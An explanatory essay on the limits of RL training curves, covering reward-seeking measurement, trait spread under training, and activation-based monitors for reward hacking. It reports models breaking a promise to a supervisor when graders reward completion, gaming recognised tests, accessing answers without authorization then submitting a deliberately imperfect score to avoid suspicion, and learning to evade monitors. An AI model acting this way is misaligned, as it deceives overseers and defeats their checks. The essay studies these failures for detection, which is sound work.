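A rising reward can't show whether the scoring criteria were good, and it may not reveal changes in how the agent works, yet researchers still sometimes treat it as proof of success. *SciLENS* (2026) trained an agent to gather and summarize scientific evidence, and its reward climbed steadily toward 80 over 1,200 steps. The paper takes this as confirmation that the agent had learned what the criteria were meant to teach. Over the same period, tool calls per task fell from about 48, then rose, then fell again, and the smooth reward curve didn't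 show these changes.

### Why different policies can have identical curves

In Verma's run, a separate accuracy test exposed the problem because the model's answers got worse. An accuracy test on the training tasks would not reveal a problem if the model answered those tasks exactly as its developers wanted but behaved differently elsewhere.

Suppose two policies choose actions with the same probabilities in every situation that training reaches. The probability of an episode is a product of the environment's probabilities and the policy's, so every episode is equally likely under both policies. The two policies therefore have the same expected reward, entropy and answer length, as well as the same expected value of any other statistic computed from graded episodes. They can still behave completely differently in situations outside training, and collecting more graded episodes would never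 reveal the difference.

Lauro Langosco and co-workers demonstrated this in 2022 with a video game in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so running right earned the same reward as seeking the coin. The researchers could tell which policy the agent had learned only by moving the coin. When they did, the agent often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Brown and Young (2026) studied such failures more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 environments that differed from the training ones.

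Two policies can also behave differently on the training tasks, but too rarely to noticeably affect the curve. If a model behaves badly on one prompt in 100,000, a run with 64,000 prompts has a 53% chance of never including such a prompt. Even if the grader scores every such case 0 instead of 1, the average reward falls by only 0.00001.

Some differences in behaviour appear in the transcripts but don't affect the score. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that a flawed grader may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. Verma describes two equally accurate search agents, one that finds its answers in the retrieved passages and one that ignores them and answers from memory. An engineer can tell these agents apart by reading their transcripts or asking about facts neither has memorized.

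### Reward-seeking in a production run

A language model might learn to do what its grader rewards instead of what its developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model gives the same answers as a model that does what its developers intend. To measure reward-seeking, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader and observed whether the model's behaviour changed.

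The method works as follows:

1. Choose a feature of behaviour that has an opposite, such as building a list in Python with a compact "comprehension" or with an explicit loop.
2. Write thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which state that graders reward comprehensions while users prefer loops. Train one copy of the model on them.
3. Train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
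4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use comprehensions.

If $p_1$ is the rate of comprehensions when the grader supposedly rewards them and $p_2$ is the rate when the grader supposedly rewards loops, the measure is the difference in log-odds,

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

A positive value means the model follows the grader's preference over users'. The documents have to present the two preferences as conflicting, because a model that learned only about the grader's might infer that users want the same thing. The researchers put this information in training documents instead of the prompt because a capable model might recognize a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

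They first checked the method on three models that they had trained to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in most tests, except with the model trained to please users, which sided slightly with the grader in three of four.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run targeted capabilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints are not the released model. The researchers tested three features of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. This required 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader's side trended upward during the run in all three pairings that included the grader. Preferences in the other three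 pairings changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints simply absorbed the documents better, since that should have affected every pairing. The rise was clear in some tests and small or uncertain in others.

Another task tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular file-editing tool, but it could complete the assignment only by breaking that promise. The documents stated either that the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

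| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty | Log-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. It stopped when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

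Models trained to cheat were also more sensitive to the grader. One version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to exploit its tests shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a researcher writing as vigji tried to replicate it with Olmo 3 and found no such effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. Olmo 3 differs from the original model in both scale and training, so the disagreement doesn't show which difference matters.

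### Which habits spread along with reward

A model can also pick up habits that its grader doesn't reward directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. Suppose a small update changes the probability of each answer $a$ from $\pi(a)$ to $\pi(a)\,(1 + \eta A(a))$, where $A$ is the advantage and $\eta$ is the size of the step. If $T(a)$ is 1 for answers with a certain trait and 0 for the rest, the trait's frequency changes by

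$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}[T A] = \eta\,\text{Cov}(T, R),$$

where $R$ is the reward. The trait spreads if answers that have it earn more than average, even if it did nothing to earn the reward.

Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one, and half of its answers are right. If 30% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones contain flattery, then flattery appears in 20% of answers overall, and its covariance with reward is $0.15 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. If training eliminates the wrong answers without changing the share of right answers that contain flattery, flattery rises to 30%. The reward curve rises from 0.5 to 1, just as it would if no answer contained flattery.

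To test the formula, *Trait Hitchhiking* trained small language models on rewards that correlated to varying degrees with an artificial trait. Traits that correlated positively with reward became more common, and those that correlated negatively became rarer. A trait that no answer displayed could not change in frequency. The formula's predictions closely matched the measured frequencies.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a broader framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which separates the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. If a habit helps in only one of ten equally common environments, training reinforces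 it in about a tenth of the episodes, whereas working out what each grader rewards can earn reward in all ten environments.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model. In the model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is unlikely at the start of training, but the less likely it is, the more varied the training must be. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* cautions that such motives are far from certain to arise, and argues that reward-seeking is only one of several motives that training could favour about equally. These arguments are reasons to check some runs more closely, particularly long ones with many kinds of task, but they don't show that any given model seeks reward.

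### What the curves do detect

Training curves show mechanical failures clearly. A loss that grows without limit means that the estimates or weights are diverging. If the entropy falls close to zero, the model has nearly stopped sampling alternatives. If reward collapses while answers hit the length limit, as in Verma's run, an overseer can tell that something is wrong without a held-out test.

Training curves can also show that the learning signal has disappeared. In GRPO, the relevant curve is the share of groups with identical rewards. A large share doesn't always mean that learning has stopped. In one of Verma's mathematics runs, a 32-billion-parameter model had a loss of zero on 70% of its steps but learned steadily from the rest. Verma recommends changing the data, the reward or the grouping when most groups have identical rewards and both the reward and held-out accuracy are flat.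 If many groups still have mixed rewards, waiting may be better.

How long to wait depends on the run. Verma found that reward curves trailed real improvements by roughly 50 to 100 steps, so an overseer can conclude almost nothing from ten flat steps. This figure comes from a single set of projects, and Verma advises engineers to measure the delay in their own runs by shifting the reward curve against the held-out curve until the two match best.

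A sudden change in reward, answer length or tool use is a good reason to read transcripts from before and after it. The model may have found a better method or a way to cheat, and either can produce the same jump in reward. A flat reward doesn't rule out a change in behaviour. When Verma rewrote the description of the search tool and resumed training, held-out accuracy changed considerably while the training score barely moved.

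The table summarizes what an engineer can learn from each signal.

| Signal | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| TD loss | Diverging estimates, and overfitting if measured on held-out data | Value errors that cancel or lie outside the data, and the quality of the policy |
| Value loss | A critic that is failing or diverging | Whether the critic can tell good steps from bad ones |
| Policy loss | Numerical trouble, if it suddenly becomes very large | Whether the policy is improving |
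| Training reward | Progress on the graded tasks, or collapse | Flaws in the grader, and behaviour outside the graded tasks |
| Share of groups with identical rewards | A weak or missing learning signal | Whether the tasks are too easy or too hard, unless read with the reward |
| Entropy | Loss of variety, or drift toward random answers | Whether the answers are good |
| KL from the starting model | How far the policy has moved, and sudden jumps | Whether the change is an improvement |
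| Held-out score | Worse answers that the training grader overrates | Behaviour that the test doesn't bring out, and changes smaller than its noise |

Engineers also need to be careful when they compare reward curves from runs that use different reward formulas. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes agents trained with three formulas and notes that reward levels are not comparable across them. A reward that gives partial credit will usually be higher than one that requires an exact match for the same answers.

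Luck also affects the comparison. In that study, one run with the formula that gave partial credit for overlapping words had a deep collapse in held-out accuracy, but another run with the same formula produced the study's highest score, 0.352. Assuming a standard deviation of five percentage points between runs, Verma estimates that detecting a real difference of five points between two training methods takes about 16 runs of each, and that a difference of two points takes about 99.

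### Held-out evaluation

A held-out evaluation is the most direct check on the training reward. If it uses new tasks but the same grader, it can show whether the model has memorized its training tasks, but it will repeat the grader's mistakes. In Verma's search run, the exact-match test revealed the problem because it gave no credit for grounding.

The test must also be large enough. For a model that is right about half the time, Verma calculates that a test of 36 questions has a 95% margin of error of 16.3 percentage points. With 500 questions the margin is 4.4 points, and with 1,000 it is 3.1. One checkpoint of the search agent scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions from TriviaQA, but 55.6% on 500. Choosing the best of many checkpoints makes this problem worse, because the one that scores highest on a small test is often the one that benefited most from chance.

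Even large tests can give different scores for the same agent. Verma reports that the best version of the search agent averaged 30.8% on one evaluation with 500 questions per dataset and about 23.1% on another. Verma had not resolved the discrepancy. This 7.7-point gap is larger than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9% that revealed the reward hacking, so the fall is convincing only if both checkpoints went through exactly the same evaluation.

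Test settings can reverse a result. One of Verma's 14-billion-parameter models scored 16.7 points higher than its starting version when both always chose the most likely next token, but 23.6 points lower when both wrote out their reasoning first. A test that limits answer length can also mark a good model wrong by cutting off its answer before the final line.

The right measure depends on how people will use the model. After one of Verma's runs, the share of problems the model solved on its first attempt rose by about two points, while the share it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. Someone who sees only one answer would prefer the trained model, but a researcher who can check 64 attempts automatically might prefer the original.

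### Repeating the same tests at every checkpoint

An accuracy test can miss a change in behaviour that doesn't affect accuracy. One remedy is to run the same behavioural tests on every checkpoint, so that engineers can see when a change began. For a search agent, the tests might count its searches and check whether the retrieved text supports its answers. Engineers might give a programming agent tasks with no automatic tests, or tasks on which cheating would be easy.

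*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a toy example in which a language model with two billion parameters answered questions, mostly about itself, and then chose its own reward from 0 to 9. Each of the 60 training runs used the same prompts in the same order, and every 50 steps the model was tested on 62 questions that were not used in training. The 60 models ended up very different from one another. Before training, the model always denied having feelings, but many of the trained versions claimed to have them, and one learned to declare that its own answers deserved full marks.

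The reward curve in such a run shows how highly the model rates itself, but not which personality it has acquired. But the behavioural tests needed controls too. Many of the trained models answered "yes" to any question, so a "yes" to a question about feelings was not informative by itself.

A capable model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Højmark and colleagues show transcripts in which models identify a conflict between users and graders as a test, then side with the users because they expect that choice to score well. Someone who looked only at the final answers would conclude that these models put users first. Tests that resemble ordinary work reduce this problem, but a good result still shows only how the model behaves in the situations tested.

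### Monitors that read a model's activations

A model's activations are the numbers its network computes as it processes text. A monitor can check them for signs of cheating that don't appear in the answer. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built monitors for three language models with seven or eight billion parameters. They fine-tuned one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, then trained a classifier to distinguish the two versions by their activations.

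They tested the monitors on these versions and on versions trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data, using GPT-4o's judgments as the correct labels. The F1 score, which is 1 when a monitor misses nothing and raises no false alarms, ranged from 0.76 to 1.00. These models learned to cheat from examples, not through reinforcement learning. The classifier also learned from labels for the model's version, not for whether a particular answer cheated, so it may partly have detected other effects of the fine-tuning.

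Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, tested a monitor on GPT-OSS-20B, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. The model wrote programs for an environment whose automatic tests had known weaknesses. For instance, a program could pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, including the right answer. The model almost never cheated before training but cheated often after 360 steps.

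The researchers prepared the monitor before this training. Another language model wrote examples of cheating, of considering a cheat but rejecting it, and of honest work. GPT-OSS-20B processed these examples, and the monitor learned to recognize the cheating passages from that model's activations. The researchers then applied the unchanged monitor to 553 answers from the trained model. Given a random token from a cheating passage and a random token from elsewhere, the monitor scored the first higher 99.5% of the time. It flagged every answer that qualified as cheating under the labelling rules and 14 others, ten of which contained passages related to cheating.

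This is strong evidence that a monitor can remain useful while a model changes. But the researchers knew which weaknesses the model might exploit and wrote examples of them in advance, so the test doesn't show that the monitor would detect an unfamiliar kind of cheating.

False alarms also matter more when cheating is rare. Fourteen false alarms among at most 553 honest answers is a rate of at least 2.5%. At that rate, if only 100 answers in 100,000 involved cheating, the monitor would flag at least 2,500 honest answers, and fewer than one alarm in 25 would be real. If the ten borderline answers count as correct detections, the false-alarm rate could be as low as 0.7%, but most alarms would still be false. An engineer could use the monitor to choose which transcripts to read, or to see whether the rate of alarms rises during training.

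Anthropic has used similar tools on its own training runs, according to Højmark and colleagues' summary of its 2026 system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it. Early snapshots of the model speculated openly about what a grader might check. In Claude Fable 5, activations differed between environments that were easy to exploit and those that were hard to exploit, and this difference grew during training. Suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, which suggests that some of the reward depended on that representation.

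The system card for Claude Mythos describes a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score might have looked suspicious. An overseer who only looks for implausibly high scores would miss this.

### When a monitor becomes part of the reward

If training lowers the reward whenever a monitor detects cheating, the model can earn more reward either by not cheating or by cheating in a way the monitor doesn't detect. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that a monitor that works early in training may therefore miss cheating later on. The alarm rate would fall whether the model stopped cheating or learned to evade the monitor, so a falling rate doesn't show that the model has become honest.

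Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared two ways of using their monitor in training. In the first, flagged passages lost reward, and heavily flagged answers also lost their credit for passing the tests. Cheating stayed close to zero for 720 steps in three runs, and the models solved more held-out problems honestly than models trained without the monitor. The monitor still flagged nearly all known examples of cheating when the researchers showed them to the trained models. A simpler monitor based on a linear classifier prevented cheating about as well.

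The second method added the monitor's score to the loss, so gradient descent could change the model's activations to lower the score directly. By step 720, the monitor no longer flagged even known examples of cheating that the researchers fed to the model. A penalty on the reward only changes which answers become more likely, so training has a less direct way to make the monitor fail. The penalty doesn't eliminate that risk, and the experiment covered one environment and a few known exploits.

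Hu and colleagues propose a method called GRAFT that uses the alarms differently. When a monitor detects cheating, training confines what the model learns from that episode to a separate set of weights, which the researchers delete afterwards. In their experiments, this could also remove kinds of cheating that the monitor had missed, while the model still learned the intended task. They have tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

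The same problem arises when the monitor is a language model trained with reinforcement learning. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes training a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When the researchers rewarded each investigation separately, the model learned to make up alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. Rewarding the better of two investigations of the same model worked more reliably. The researchers also had to include models with no hidden bad behaviour to keep false accusations rare.
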